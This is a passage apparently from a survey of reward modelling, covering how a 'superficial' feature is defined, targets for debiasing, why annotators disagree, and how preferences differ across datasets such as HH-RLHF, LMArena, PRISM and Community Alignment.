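A third view ties quality to purpose. Peter Geach observed in *Good and Evil* (1956) that "good" works like "big". A big flea is big only for a flea, and we likewise have to know what kind of thing something is to judge whether it is good. An answer would be good as an answer to a particular question from a particular person. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give a formal counterpart in which the best degree of conciseness is higher for a summary than for creative writing, so the effect of conciseness on the reward depends on the prompt. If that is right, hardly any feature is superficial everywhere, and a feature list that applies to all prompts will be wrong for some of them. The purpose is hard to find out because users often don't state it, and a developer may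 not want to serve some purposes, such as cheating in an exam.

Finally, quality may rest on a standard that does not depend on anyone's preferences or plans, and truth is the obvious candidate. Layout and courtesy are superficial by that standard. Hedging is not, since "this may work" can be true when "this will work" is false. But truth alone is not enough to make a response good. "Two and two make four" is always true, but it is usually a bad answer because it is irrelevant to the question, and relevance depends on the asker's purpose.

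The views disagree about quite ordinary cases:

| Quality is… | A made-up reference that readers trust | Bullet points in a recipe | A kind opening line to a bereaved user |
|---|---|---|---|
| what people choose | improves the answer | improve it if people pick them | improves it if people pick it |
| what they would choose if informed | makes it worse | improve it if people who have cooked from both versions still prefer them | improves it if it still appeals on reflection |
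| fitness for the asker's purpose | makes it worse for anyone who needs the source | improve it if they help the cook | improves it if the user came for comfort |
| truth | makes it worse | superficial | superficial |

The field's vocabulary can hide these disagreements because some of its terms describe and evaluate at the same time. Bernard Williams called such concepts "thick" in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), with treachery and courage among his examples. "Padding" and "flattery" are thick, while "length" and "agreement" are not. Liu and colleagues define length bias as a preference for longer or shorter answers "independent of response quality", and verbosity bias as a preference for "unnecessarily detailed or repetitive" ones. It is hard to object to removing either bias, because both definitions already assume that the feature does no good. The difficulty is in detecting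 the feature with a program, since a word count can measure an answer's length but not whether its detail is necessary.

### Three targets for a correction

After choosing a feature, a designer must still decide how the corrected reward should treat it. Researchers have pursued at least three different targets, and they often call all of them debiasing.

The strictest target is invariance, meaning that the feature has no effect on the reward. The tied pairs described in the previous section are meant to produce this. Invariance makes sense if the feature never affects quality, but few features would meet that condition if quality means fitness for purpose.

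Another option is to match people's own sensitivity to the feature. If 60% of readers prefer the bulleted version, its score should lead by log(0.60/0.40), or about 0.41. A reward model that predicts 75% gives it a lead of 1.10, so the correction should remove only the excess of 0.69. If the model predicts 52%, the correction should increase the reward for bullets, whereas strict invariance would reduce it. A designer who thinks quality is what people choose should aim for this match, and one who thinks quality is what informed people prefer can match the choices of informed readers.

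The last target is no sensitivity once correctness is held fixed, which means that among equally correct answers, the average score should not vary with the feature. This demands more than strict invariance in one respect. Strict invariance compares two versions of the same answer, so a long answer can still outscore a different, shorter one because of its content. With correctness held fixed, if some correct answers are longer because they include a helpful explanation, they cannot score higher on average than correct answers without one. This is desirable only if correctness is the only thing that makes an answer good. The "conditional" penalty of Wang and colleagues comes close to this target, using the annotator's label in place of correctness.

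Benchmarks often check only that correctness outweighs style, which is a weaker condition than ignoring style. *SteerRM* reports that many reward models do little better than chance on the hard part of RM-Bench, a test that sets style against substance. These models often score a well-presented wrong answer above a plain right one, which is a serious fault on nearly any view of quality. But suppose a reward model gives two points for correctness and 0.2 for bullets. It would pass every such test, because the right answer would always score higher. Training with it would still favour bulleted answers among the correct ones. With the KL penalty weight β at 0.1, they could become up to 7.4 times as likely as plain answers that were equally probable before training.

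Liu and colleagues tested BiasReducer against more than one of these standards. They describe RM-Bench-Hard as setting style against quality, and their own Arena-StyleConflict as setting style against human preference. Their gain was largest on Arena-StyleConflict, where a reward model scores well by agreeing with people who chose the plainer answer, whether or not that answer was more accurate.

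## Why annotators disagree about the same two answers

A test built on human preference, such as Arena-StyleConflict, treats the answer that people chose as the right one. On many pairs, other people would have chosen differently. If annotators split over a long and a short answer, some may have read carelessly, or they may have different tastes or want the answer for different purposes. Whether a reward model should ignore length depends on the cause. Most preference datasets hold only one label for each pair, so they can't be used to tell these causes apart.

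### How often annotators split

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) analysed and released individual annotators' labels for two datasets that had previously included only combined labels. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers, each compared by four annotators, who could call a tie or prefer one answer slightly or significantly. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five annotators scored each answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues turned these scores into preferences, counting a one-point difference as slight and anything larger as significant.

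A pair of answers counts as diverging here if its annotators preferred different answers and at least one preference was more than slight. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverge. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each answer had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it. Agreement was low, with a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. This measure is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and it penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

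The rates are hard to compare because the two groups of annotators did different tasks. MultiPref had 189 annotators and HelpSteer2 roughly 1,000, all in the United States. The original release of HelpSteer2 also left out pairs with high disagreement as part of data cleaning, but Zhang and colleagues put them back.

### Ten possible causes

To find out why annotators disagree, Zhang and colleagues read 100 disputed pairs of answers from each dataset and listed ten causes. Three of the researchers then used the list to label 50 new pairs from each dataset and checked how well their labels matched.

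| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
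| Refusals | Two ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes in the answers | 14% | 24% |

Each column adds up to about 160% because a disagreement can have several causes. In one disagreement attributed to verbosity, a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two answers are 356 and 53 words long. The shares depend on the prompts as well as the annotators. For example, disagreements over refusals are common in MultiPref, which takes some of its prompts from a dataset about harmlessness.

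The coders agreed moderately well. Kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2 when two coders had to name exactly the same set of causes, and a measure that gives partial credit for overlapping sets was 0.68 and 0.62. The samples are small, so a share of 38% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points with 100 pairs and about 13 with 50. Verbosity is the most common cause in both datasets, but the order of the rarer causes could easily change in another sample.

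In *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in Anthropic-HH, a widely used set of chats labelled for helpfulness and harmlessness. They had annotators judge some of its pairs again and sorted the pairs on which they disagreed by cause. They attributed 37% to different thresholds for the same criterion, 29% to different criteria, 28% to subjective questions and only 2% to a clear mistake in the original label. In one of their examples, a user wants a program that reads e-books aloud. An annotator who values precision will choose the answer that asks about the user's budget, while one who values speed will choose the answer that names a program at once.

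Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual predilections rather than annotators' errors. The table supports the first claim better than the second, because its list has no category for careless annotation. If someone clicked the wrong button on a pair of unequal length, the coders would probably have attributed the disagreement to verbosity. The "errors" category is easy to misread because it covers mistakes in the answers, which some annotators miss and others forgive. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position: From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, cite the study as attributing fewer than 25% of the disagreements to "pure annotation error", which the study did not measure.

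### What a majority label hides

Developers commonly combine several annotators' labels by majority vote, so a pair of answers that split annotators three to one gets the same label as a unanimous pair. If a reward model trains on all four labels of the split pair, the Bradley-Terry loss is smallest when the model predicts a 75% preference for the majority's choice, which means scoring it 1.10 points above the other answer. If the model trains on the majority label alone, the loss keeps falling as that gap grows, however large it gets.

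Majority voting also exaggerates widespread preferences. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer the longer answer in any pair. A panel of three will then favour it 65% of the time, and a panel of five 68% of the time. The extra reward that a model learns to give the longer answer rises from 0.41 with individual labels to 0.61 with panels of three and 0.77 with panels of five. Some of the "length bias" later found in such a model therefore comes from the voting rule rather than from annotators' preferences.

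Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on either combined or individual labels and tested them on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. A model trained to predict combined HelpSteer2 scores put the preferred answer ahead by 1.57 points when annotators agreed, 1.34 when they had strong and opposite preferences, and 0.86 when most had called a tie. The lead on strongly divided pairs was therefore closer to the lead on agreed pairs than to the lead on ties. Training on every individual label made the models less decisive overall, but their leads on divided and agreed pairs were still similar.

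Language models used as judges have the same problem. On MultiPref, a judge that was allowed to declare a tie picked a winner about as often when annotators disagreed (73.8% of pairs) as when they agreed (73.1%).

### Rewards with a spread

As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues propose distributional reward models, which predict a range of possible rewards instead of a single score. In one version, the reward for each answer follows a normal distribution, and the model predicts its mean and standard deviation. The difference between two rewards determines the label. A difference of less than 0.5 in either direction means a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 a slight preference, and 1.5 or more a significant one. Training brings the predicted probabilities of these labels as close as possible to the labels the annotators gave.

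In two invented pairs of answers, the score difference averages zero. In the first pair its standard deviation is 0.5, and the model predicts that 68% of annotators will call a tie and almost none will have a significant preference. In the second it is 2, and the model predicts that 20% will call a tie and 45% will have a significant preference, split evenly between the two answers. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model gives each answer a 50% chance of being preferred in both pairs. The same ambiguity affects the tied pairs that designers use to teach invariance. A score difference of zero can mean that nobody cares about a feature, or that half the readers want it and the other half can't stand it.

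Zhang and colleagues used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to test whether the models could recognise divided pairs. AUROC is the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen divided pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen agreed pair. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

| Model | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 0.458 | 0.482 |
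| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 0.438 | 0.489 |
| Mean and spread | 0.615 | 0.582 |
| Predicted distribution of 1–5 scores | – | 0.648 |

A small gap between a Bradley-Terry model's scores for two answers identified divided pairs slightly less well than a coin toss would. The best distributional models improved on this by about 0.16, to 0.648. That is a real gain, but they still rank a divided pair below one annotators agreed on about 35% of the time. The version with a mean and a spread predicted annotators' choices as accurately as Bradley-Terry did.

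A large spread shows that annotators are likely to disagree, but not why. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) tries to separate the reasons in advance by filtering out logically inconsistent labels as errors and modeling the remaining disagreement as genuine ambiguity. But it models only disagreement in which annotators still rank the answers in the same order. For instance, they might agree that one answer is good, while one annotator rates the other answer normal and another rates it bad. This leaves out the harder case, in which annotators prefer different answers.

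### Mistake, taste or purpose

Annotators may split over a long and a short answer because some of them made mistakes. Random mistakes pull the measured preference towards 50%, and the remedy is better labels rather than training the reward model to ignore length. Mistakes caused by the feature itself, such as overlooking a wrong dose because the answer is long and tidy, do give a designer good reason to correct the reward. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), which recorded how people read answers before choosing, provides a little evidence against plain carelessness. Reading less of an answer was not associated with more disagreement, although re-reading was associated with agreement.

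If annotators disagree because of taste, two readers with the same purpose and all the relevant facts would still choose different answers, and no single ranking would suit both. A reward that ignores length may suit neither reader, because length would then depend on the starting model and on whatever else the reward scores highly. A length setting that users control would serve both better.

When annotators disagree because they have different purposes, a longer answer is better for some users and worse for others. Pooled data can hide this completely. If half of all users need a short answer, half need a long one, and each group's preferred version leads by two points, then every user picks the version they need 88% of the time. The longer answer still wins exactly half of all comparisons, and a designer who saw only that total could take it as proof that length is superficial.

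Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, tested how much purposes explain disagreement by telling judges more about the person asking. Three language models all classified 1,881 of 3,580 queries, drawn from five datasets, as needing more context. For each of these, the models wrote follow-up questions with possible answers. For "Is coffee good for you?", the context might be that the user has high blood pressure. Three people then judged each pair of responses to a query, with or without this context.

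When Malaviya and colleagues kept the answers the same and gave context only to the judges, agreement among people rose for all three pairs of models, from 70.7% to 75.0%, from 66.0% to 71.3% and from 71.3% to 74.0%. (A panel that splits two to one counts as 66%.) None of these increases was statistically significant. Agreement among language models acting as judges rose by 8 to 11 points, and all of these increases were significant. Context changed the language models' overall winner for all three pairs, but it didn't change the human judges' winner for any of them. Purposes therefore seem to explain some of the disagreement among people, but much of it remained after the judges were given about ten facts about the user. Those facts were invented, and real users might have supplied more relevant ones.

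Context also cut by 5 to 7 points the share of judgements that rested on what Malaviya and colleagues call surface-level criteria. These include length and conciseness, while completeness and level of detail count as content. A judge who found an answer "too long" would be applying a surface-level criterion and one who found it "too detailed" would be judging content, even if both had the same paragraph in mind.

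### What a split over verbosity proves

Zhang and colleagues make a similar division. They define "response style" as covering preferences influenced mainly by an individual's tastes rather than by content, and they include verbosity. But they describe verbosity as a dispute over how much detail and explanation, or how many examples, an answer should have, and examples are content. They also include complexity, although they say that such disputes arise over answers written for users with "different backgrounds and goals". Someone meeting Schrödinger's cat for the first time needs a different explanation from a physics student because their purposes differ. If the table seems to show that most disagreement is a matter of taste, that is partly a result of how the paper defines response style.

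Disagreement about verbosity doesn't show that verbosity is a matter of taste, because people also disagree about matters of fact, such as whether an answer contains an error. To show that taste explains the disagreement, a researcher would have to rule out mistakes and different needs, for instance by checking that careful readers with the same purpose still disagree. The study did not include such a check, and the coders worked from answers that differed in much besides length.

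The opposite conclusion, that verbosity must matter because people argue about it, fails too. A split can show that verbosity influences choices, but readers may differ only in how easily padding impresses them. Both treatments appear in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook. It lists verbosity bias as an error in preference data, because longer answers look more helpful, and it also notes that one user may like a detailed answer that another finds too verbose. A given dataset may well contain both, and the labels look the same in either case. (Whether longer answers are in fact better is a separate question, which needs evidence about the answers.)

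Some disagreements may exist only because annotators had to pick one answer. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysian participants to mark each of three answers to a prompt as acceptable or not, with three people judging each prompt. For 85 of 107 prompts (79%), a majority accepted at least two answers. But participants accepted 65% of all answers, and if they had done so at random and independently of one another, about 80% of prompts would have met the same test. The 79% figure is therefore not strong evidence of hidden agreement between rival viewpoints. The study still shows that people often accept more than one answer, which is lost when they can vote only for a single winner.

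### Annotators who disagree with themselves

In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that annotators often had no preference to express, contrary to what every explanation so far has assumed. They draw on sixty years of survey research, beginning with Philip Converse's 1964 finding that many people gave nearly unrelated answers when asked the same political question again later. They distinguish genuine preferences from three other kinds of response: "non-attitudes", which people make up to satisfy the questioner; "constructed preferences", which people form on the spot from whatever stands out; and measurement artifacts, such as those caused by a misunderstood task.

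Ghafouri and colleagues looked for cases in which one person had rated nearly the same thing twice on a scale from 0 to 100, and called the ratings inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points. They used two datasets, PRISM, in which people rated chatbot answers, and PluriHarms, in which 100 annotators rated how harmful various prompts were. The ratings were inconsistent in 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%). In a robustness check on a much larger pool of PRISM pairs, the rate was about 55%, so the true extent of the inconsistency is uncertain.

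They then classified by hand the 44 PRISM cases in which the prompt, answer and model were all identical. They judged 57% to be non-attitudes, 32% constructed preferences, 9% artifacts and 2% (a single case) a genuine but unsettled preference. One annotator rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 once and 54 another time, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one reading and evasive on the other. All 44 cases had inconsistent ratings, so these percentages don't measure how common non-attitudes are among annotations in general.

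PluriHarms compared prompts that made the same request in different words. Ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of these comparisons. However, there were only three such pairs of prompts, and a single researcher had judged them equivalent. Both prompts in one pair asked for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, but one mentioned "ignoring alarms" and the other mentioned maximising power output. A careful annotator might reasonably find the first more worrying.

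The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average, and when Ghafouri and colleagues removed the less consistent half, the majority verdict flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Here they measured inconsistency by how much a person's ratings varied within a theme, such as self-harm, compared with how much they varied overall. Someone who rates every prompt on a theme near 100 therefore counts as consistent, while someone who separates mild prompts from severe ones may not. This measure could by itself produce some of the link between consistency and higher ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues say nobody yet knows whether filtering annotators this way makes reward models better.

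Their argument probably applies more to ratings of harm than to ordinary comparisons of two answers. They accept that many comparisons rest on stable preferences, particularly when one answer is clearly better. The argument is strongest when two answers are about equally good, because an annotator without a preference may choose by whatever is easiest to see, such as length. Correcting for length in those pairs would not overrule anyone's considered view.

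People can also be erratic on single items and still have steady habits. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied four annotators who judged whether one sentence follows from another and explained their judgements. A classifier could identify the annotator 57% of the time from one label and explanation, compared with 25% by chance, and 96% of the time from averages of 50 such pairs. These habits partly concern how people write explanations, so the result doesn't establish that annotators have steady preferences about chatbot answers. But it suggests that researchers should look for such preferences across many judgements by the same person.

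### Keeping the disagreement

Xu and colleagues use the term "human label variation" for legitimate differences between annotators, as distinct from errors and from ties, where annotators have no preference. They say researchers first treated this variation as noise to remove and later as a signal that could improve models. They want it treated as an end in itself (*Selbstzweck*) because it embodies the plurality of human values that alignment is supposed to respect. In one of their examples, a request for five blue cocktails, one annotator preferred the answer that went straight to the recipes and another preferred the one with a friendly introduction. A majority label would discard one of these preferences even though neither annotator had made a mistake.

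Xu and colleagues concede that legitimate variation remains difficult to separate from error, even with annotators' written reasons. Without that separation, a policy of preserving variation also preserves the votes of annotators fooled by a made-up reference. A chatbot answering the cocktail question must still either include the introduction or leave it out. For situations that require a single decision, Xu and colleagues point to courts, which issue one binding ruling and record the dissenting opinions.

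The proposal that dataset builders publish each annotator's labels holds up even for someone who sees no intrinsic value in disagreement. Designers who want only the majority label can compute it from the individual labels, which can't be recovered if only the majority is published. MultiPref's annotators judged about 225 pairs each, enough to check whether someone who prefers the shorter answer to one prompt also prefers it for others. A preference that holds across all kinds of prompts suggests personal taste, while one that changes with the kind of question suggests that it depends on the answer's purpose.

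## How preferences differ between datasets and countries

Preferences can differ between whole datasets, as well as between annotators comparing the same two answers. This affects designers because they often train one reward model on several public datasets, or collect labels from one group of people and release the resulting model to another. If annotators favor jokes in one dataset but not in another, designers cannot decide from a single dataset whether a reward model should ignore jokes.

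Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, compared seven widely used preference datasets. Most of their analysis concerns five of them:

| Dataset | Who chose | What they chose between |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (also called Anthropic-HH) | paid annotators | answers from language models |
| LMArena | visitors to a public website for comparing chatbots | answers from two chatbots |
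| Reddit | forum members, through upvotes | comments on forum posts |
| PRISM | 1,500 paid participants | short answers from 21 models |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 paid annotators in five countries | answers from one model, most of them written to show diverse values |

### Finding features without a list

Movva and colleagues start from the pairs of answers instead of a list of features, which lets them find features that nobody suspected. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the researchers subtract one answer's numbers from the other's. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learns to rebuild this difference from a few features. It learns 32 features for each dataset and uses about four of them for any one pair. A feature's sign shows which answer has more of it. An emoji feature, for instance, is positive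 if the first answer has more emojis.

At this point the features are only numbers. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes what sets the two answers apart. Another model applies the description to 300 further pairs, and the researchers discard the feature unless these judgements correlate significantly with it. Lastly, they estimate how each surviving feature relates to the annotators' choices:

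P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(α + β × z + γ × ℓ)

Here z is how much more answer A has of the feature than answer B, ℓ is their difference in word count, and α is a constant. The coefficient β is the effect of the feature with length held constant. Movva and colleagues also express this effect as a change in win rate, which is how much an answer's predicted chance of winning changes when it has more of the feature than its rival rather than less.

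Movva and colleagues checked the features in several ways. A simple model using only the features achieved, on average, 67% of a fine-tuned reward model's improvement over guessing. For HH-RLHF the figure was only 30%, so much of what drives choices in that dataset remains unexplained. Where Community Alignment annotators had explained their choices, the explanations matched at least one of the pair's active features 60% of the time, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features. The effects are still correlations, and Movva and colleagues point out that a model can learn to reward a feature whether or not it caused anyone's choice.

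A useful distinction is between measurable and expressed preferences. A preference is measurable if the candidate answers differ in the relevant feature, so that choices between them could reveal it. It is expressed if the feature does predict the choices. Researchers can work out which preferences are measurable before they pay for any labels.

PRISM and Community Alignment both gave annotators the same instruction, to talk to the chatbot about something that reflected their values. PRISM took its answers from 21 models that differ in tone, style and willingness to engage with the question. Community Alignment had one model write several answers with "diverse values". These differ in subject, such as whether they mention the environment or community ties, but their style is fairly consistent. If all the answers in a dataset have the same tone, annotators can't express a preference about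 tone, and a designer could easily mistake that for indifference.

### The same feature, opposite effects

Several of the features concern how sure an answer sounds:

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14 |
| LMArena | uses cautious, noncommittal framing, such as disclaimers | −21 |
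| PRISM | expresses uncertainty instead of answering | −10 |
| PRISM | asserts definitive opinions instead of uncertainty or neutrality | −8 |
| Reddit | gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 |
| Community Alignment | makes the answer depend on the person's preferences and circumstances | +1 |

The Reddit and PRISM preferences concern different features, so they don't show that Reddit users like confidence and PRISM participants don't. One person could hold all of these preferences. Someone may want a definite answer about how to remove a stain and a balanced one about abortion, which is the kind of topic PRISM encouraged. PRISM participants also marked down answers that declined to give any opinion on a controversial topic (−14 points). They seem to have wanted the chatbot to engage with the question without taking sides.

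The HH-RLHF feature also combines hedging with evasion. "It will probably rain" and "I'm not sure what you mean" both express uncertainty, but only the first answers a question about the weather. The loss of 14 points therefore doesn't isolate the effect of an honest "probably", and a designer who corrected for it as a bias against hedging might reward evasive answers. Movva and colleagues see the opposite danger in leaving the data alone, which is that a model trained on annotators' choices could learn to avoid expressing uncertainty altogether, even though the annotators may only have wanted an answer where one was possible.

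To compare preferences across datasets, Movva and colleagues chose 12 descriptions general enough to apply to any dataset. They had a language model judge which answer fitted each description better in 10,000 pairs from each dataset. Some preferences changed sign between datasets. Flippant jokes raised the predicted win rate on Reddit and LMArena but lowered it in HH-RLHF. A critical stance that stressed harms and negative consequences raised it on Reddit but lowered it in Community Alignment. LMArena visitors strongly preferred an informal tone, while PRISM participants disliked it more than any other feature on the list.

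These reversals matter when developers mix datasets. In an invented example, jokes win 60% of otherwise equal comparisons in one dataset and 40% in another. A designer takes three pairs from the first for every pair from the second, and trains a reward model that treats jokes the same way for every prompt. Jokes win 55% of comparisons in the mixture, so the model adds 0.20 points for them. If the proportions were reversed, it would deduct 0.20 points. Whether the model rewards or penalizes jokes therefore depends on the mixing ratio, which the designer may have chosen for other reasons. A real reward model also takes the prompt as input and could learn to reward jokes only in replies to Reddit-style posts, but ordinary training doesn't guarantee this.

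Other preferences were more stable. Movva and colleagues report that direct, relevant answers and structured formatting did well across datasets. Headings, lists and bold type raised the win rate by 19 points on LMArena, and using prose instead of lists lowered it by 48 points in Community Alignment. The preference for structure is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one group of annotators, though this doesn't show that structure improves the answers.

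### Two preferences that designers might overrule

Annotators in Community Alignment disliked sustainability more than any other topic, and its presence lowered an answer's win rate by 34 points. Judging by the examples, they probably objected to its irrelevance. The model that wrote the answers was instructed to represent diverse values, so it raised sustainability where nobody had asked about it. When one user asked for stylish outfits for a formal event, the losing answer recommended renting or buying second-hand for the sake of the environment. Politics doesn't seem to explain the dislike, because about three quarters of the annotators who placed themselves on a left-right scale chose the centre or the left. A reward model trained on these choices could learn to penalise sustainability even in an answer about recycling.

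On LMArena, refusing the user's request had the largest effect of any feature, lowering the win rate by 31 points. In the pairs where this feature was strongest, one answer typically declined a request for toxic or sexual material and the other supplied it. Movva and colleagues swapped the "preferred" and "rejected" labels on the 1,000 most extreme pairs and retrained a reward model. Its accuracy on the safety questions of RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would score 25%), and it did about as well as before on everything else.

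Few developers would object to that correction, but the swapped labels reflected real preferences, not clerical errors. The visitors had preferred the answer that complied, and the researchers overruled them for safety. Movva and colleagues call such annotations "misaligned", which, like "spurious", is a judgement of the preference as well as a description. The same method would work just as well on preferences about humour or formatting, where the case for overruling people is much weaker.

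### How much annotators differ on each feature

An average effect can hide disagreement within a dataset. Community Alignment records who made each choice, which allowed Movva and colleagues to give every annotator a separate weight for each feature. They assume that these weights follow a normal distribution:

β for annotator a ~ Normal(β, τ²)

The mean β is the average preference for a feature, and τ measures how much annotators' preferences vary around it. Movva and colleagues measure subjectivity with τ. A feature that all annotators dislike strongly and equally has a strongly negative β and a τ near zero.

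| Feature | Average β | Spread τ |
|---|---|---|
| Prose instead of an itemised list | −0.37 | 0.42 |
| Unstructured prose instead of an outline or letter template | −0.25 | 0.22 |
| Practical suggestions instead of ethical or systemic critique | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Avoids discussing food or cooking | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The use of prose rather than lists was by far the most subjective feature. For the average annotator, an increase of one standard deviation in this feature multiplies the odds of choosing an answer by e^(−0.37), or 0.69. For an annotator whose weight on the feature is two standard deviations above average, it multiplies them by 1.6. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of annotators prefer paragraphs to lists. This is roughly the share of an assumed bell curve of annotators' weights that lies above zero, so it depends on that assumption and is not a count of individuals. By the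 same reasoning, only about 4% of annotators would prefer an ethical or systemic critique to practical suggestions.

The result fits the finding that verbosity and format cause many of the splits within single pairs. A reward model that follows the average favours lists, which matches the preference of about four fifths of these annotators. Making the model invariant to lists for everyone would discard a preference that nearly all of them have, either for or against lists.

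### Personalising only some features

Movva and colleagues tested an alternative in which the reward model learns each person's weight for layout. They first fitted a general model to annotators who had labelled relatively few conversations. For each of the more active annotators, they then used up to 16 conversations to adjust only the weight on prose versus lists. The adjustment starts from the average, so a person with little data gets almost the same model as everyone else.

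With 16 conversations, the adjusted model predicted the annotator's remaining choices better, raising AUROC by up to 1.1%. This gain is small, but it comes from a single feature. When few conversations were available, choosing those whose answers differed most in layout helped. Only one dataset had enough labels per person for this test.

Movva and colleagues deliberately limited which features they personalised. Personalising everything might predict choices better, but it could also show people only political views they already hold. They consider layout low-risk and political or value-laden features riskier. This is sensible as a general rule, but someone still has to sort the features, and even layout can mislead. For example, a tidy list can make wrong drug doses look more credible.

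### Five countries and 21 models

Community Alignment grew out of a project on whether preference data can represent people with different values. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, began with a survey of 15,000 people, 3,000 each from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The samples were nationally representative in age, gender, education and region. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing, with four possible answers to each.

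The answers were two or three sentences long. One was the ordinary reply of a language model, Llama-3.3-70B. The researchers selected the other three to represent the two ends of a value dimension and a balanced position between them. They used two dimensions from the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional values, such as religion and respect for authority, to secular-rational ones, and the second from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which stress autonomy and diversity. An answer scores 1 at the secular or self-expressive end, 0.5 if balanced and 0 at the other end. A person's score is the average over the answers they chose.

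In all five countries, most people scored near the middle, but substantial numbers fell into each of the four combinations of values. Scores differed little between countries, although the same two dimensions explain many differences between countries in the World Values Survey, whose questions concern God, abortion and national pride. Zhang, Milli and colleagues suggest that this is because the prompts were everyday requests. For such requests, a designer would learn little from someone's country about which values they want in an answer, and a separate reward model for each country would miss most of the variation.

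The models varied much less than the people. The researchers had 21 models answer the same prompts, and a GPT-4o judge placed their answers on the two dimensions. In English, nearly all the models fell in the secular and self-expressive region, which contained only 41% of the human preference scores. Models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly, but in Hindi some shifted towards traditional and survival values.

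The 41% figure measures how narrow a range of values the models cover. It is a weaker measure of how satisfied users are, and the other 59% don't necessarily dislike what models write. The main analysis leaves out every case in which a participant chose the ordinary Llama answer, because including it would usually give one end of the scale two options out of four. Participants chose that answer 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India, compared with 25% if they had picked at random. When the researchers put these choices back in, scores moved towards self-expression, but a wide spread remained in every country, so the evidence that people differ is solid.

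The difference between 61% and 35% could reflect values, the quality of the translations or the style of the Llama answer, and we can't tell from the survey which of these explains it.

### Why the candidate answers matter

Many preferences about values can't be measured with a model's ordinary answers, because those answers often don't express the values. When Zhang, Milli and colleagues sampled sets of four ordinary answers from a model, on average 15% of the sets included a traditional answer and 30% included a survival-oriented one. The shares rose to 60% for traditional answers and 53% for survival-oriented ones when they asked the model to write four answers at once that represented diverse values.

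In one experiment, a judge model labelled answers as if it preferred traditional values, and the researchers trained a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, directly on the resulting pairs. The same judge then compared the trained model's answers with the original model's. When the training pairs used ordinary answers from one model, the judge found the trained model's answers more traditional 49% of the time, so training had no measurable effect. The figure was 56% with PRISM's answers from 21 models and 81% with the deliberately varied answers. The judge was the same throughout, so the difference came from the answers it had to choose between.

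The researchers used this method to build the Community Alignment dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons. They hired its 3,603 annotators separately from the survey participants, in the same five countries. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts.

The method increases variety in what answers recommend. A similar prompt could ask for variety in tone, length or expressed confidence. But forced variety introduces distortions of its own when it produces answers that no sensible model would give, as in the sustainability example.

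### PRISM and its 50-word limit

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English-speaking participants born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, including samples meant to represent the populations of Britain and the United States. Participants first described themselves and what they wanted from a chatbot, then held three kinds of conversation: on any topic, on something that reflected their values, and on something controversial in their community. Up to four models answered each opening message, and participants rated every answer on a slider from "terrible" to "perfect". The dataset covers 8,011 conversations, and a follow-up called PRISM-X builds on it.

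The models' rankings varied by participants' region. Compared with their overall ranks, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among participants in the United States, one version of Llama fell seven in Asia, and a Mistral model rose seven in Africa. Some of this is probably chance, since Kirk and colleagues found that random samples of 100 people produced quite different rankings among the top ten models. Some of their regional groups also cover only a few countries. And because models differ in knowledge, opinions and style, a change in a model's rank doesn't show what people liked about it.

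A second analysis covered the case where only some people choose the model that everyone will use. Choosing by the ratings of 100 American men tended to give the American sample as a whole a lower-rated model than choosing by the ratings of 100 people drawn from the full sample. Even the most popular model in the American sample had only a 45% chance of being a given person's favourite among the models they saw in an opening turn.

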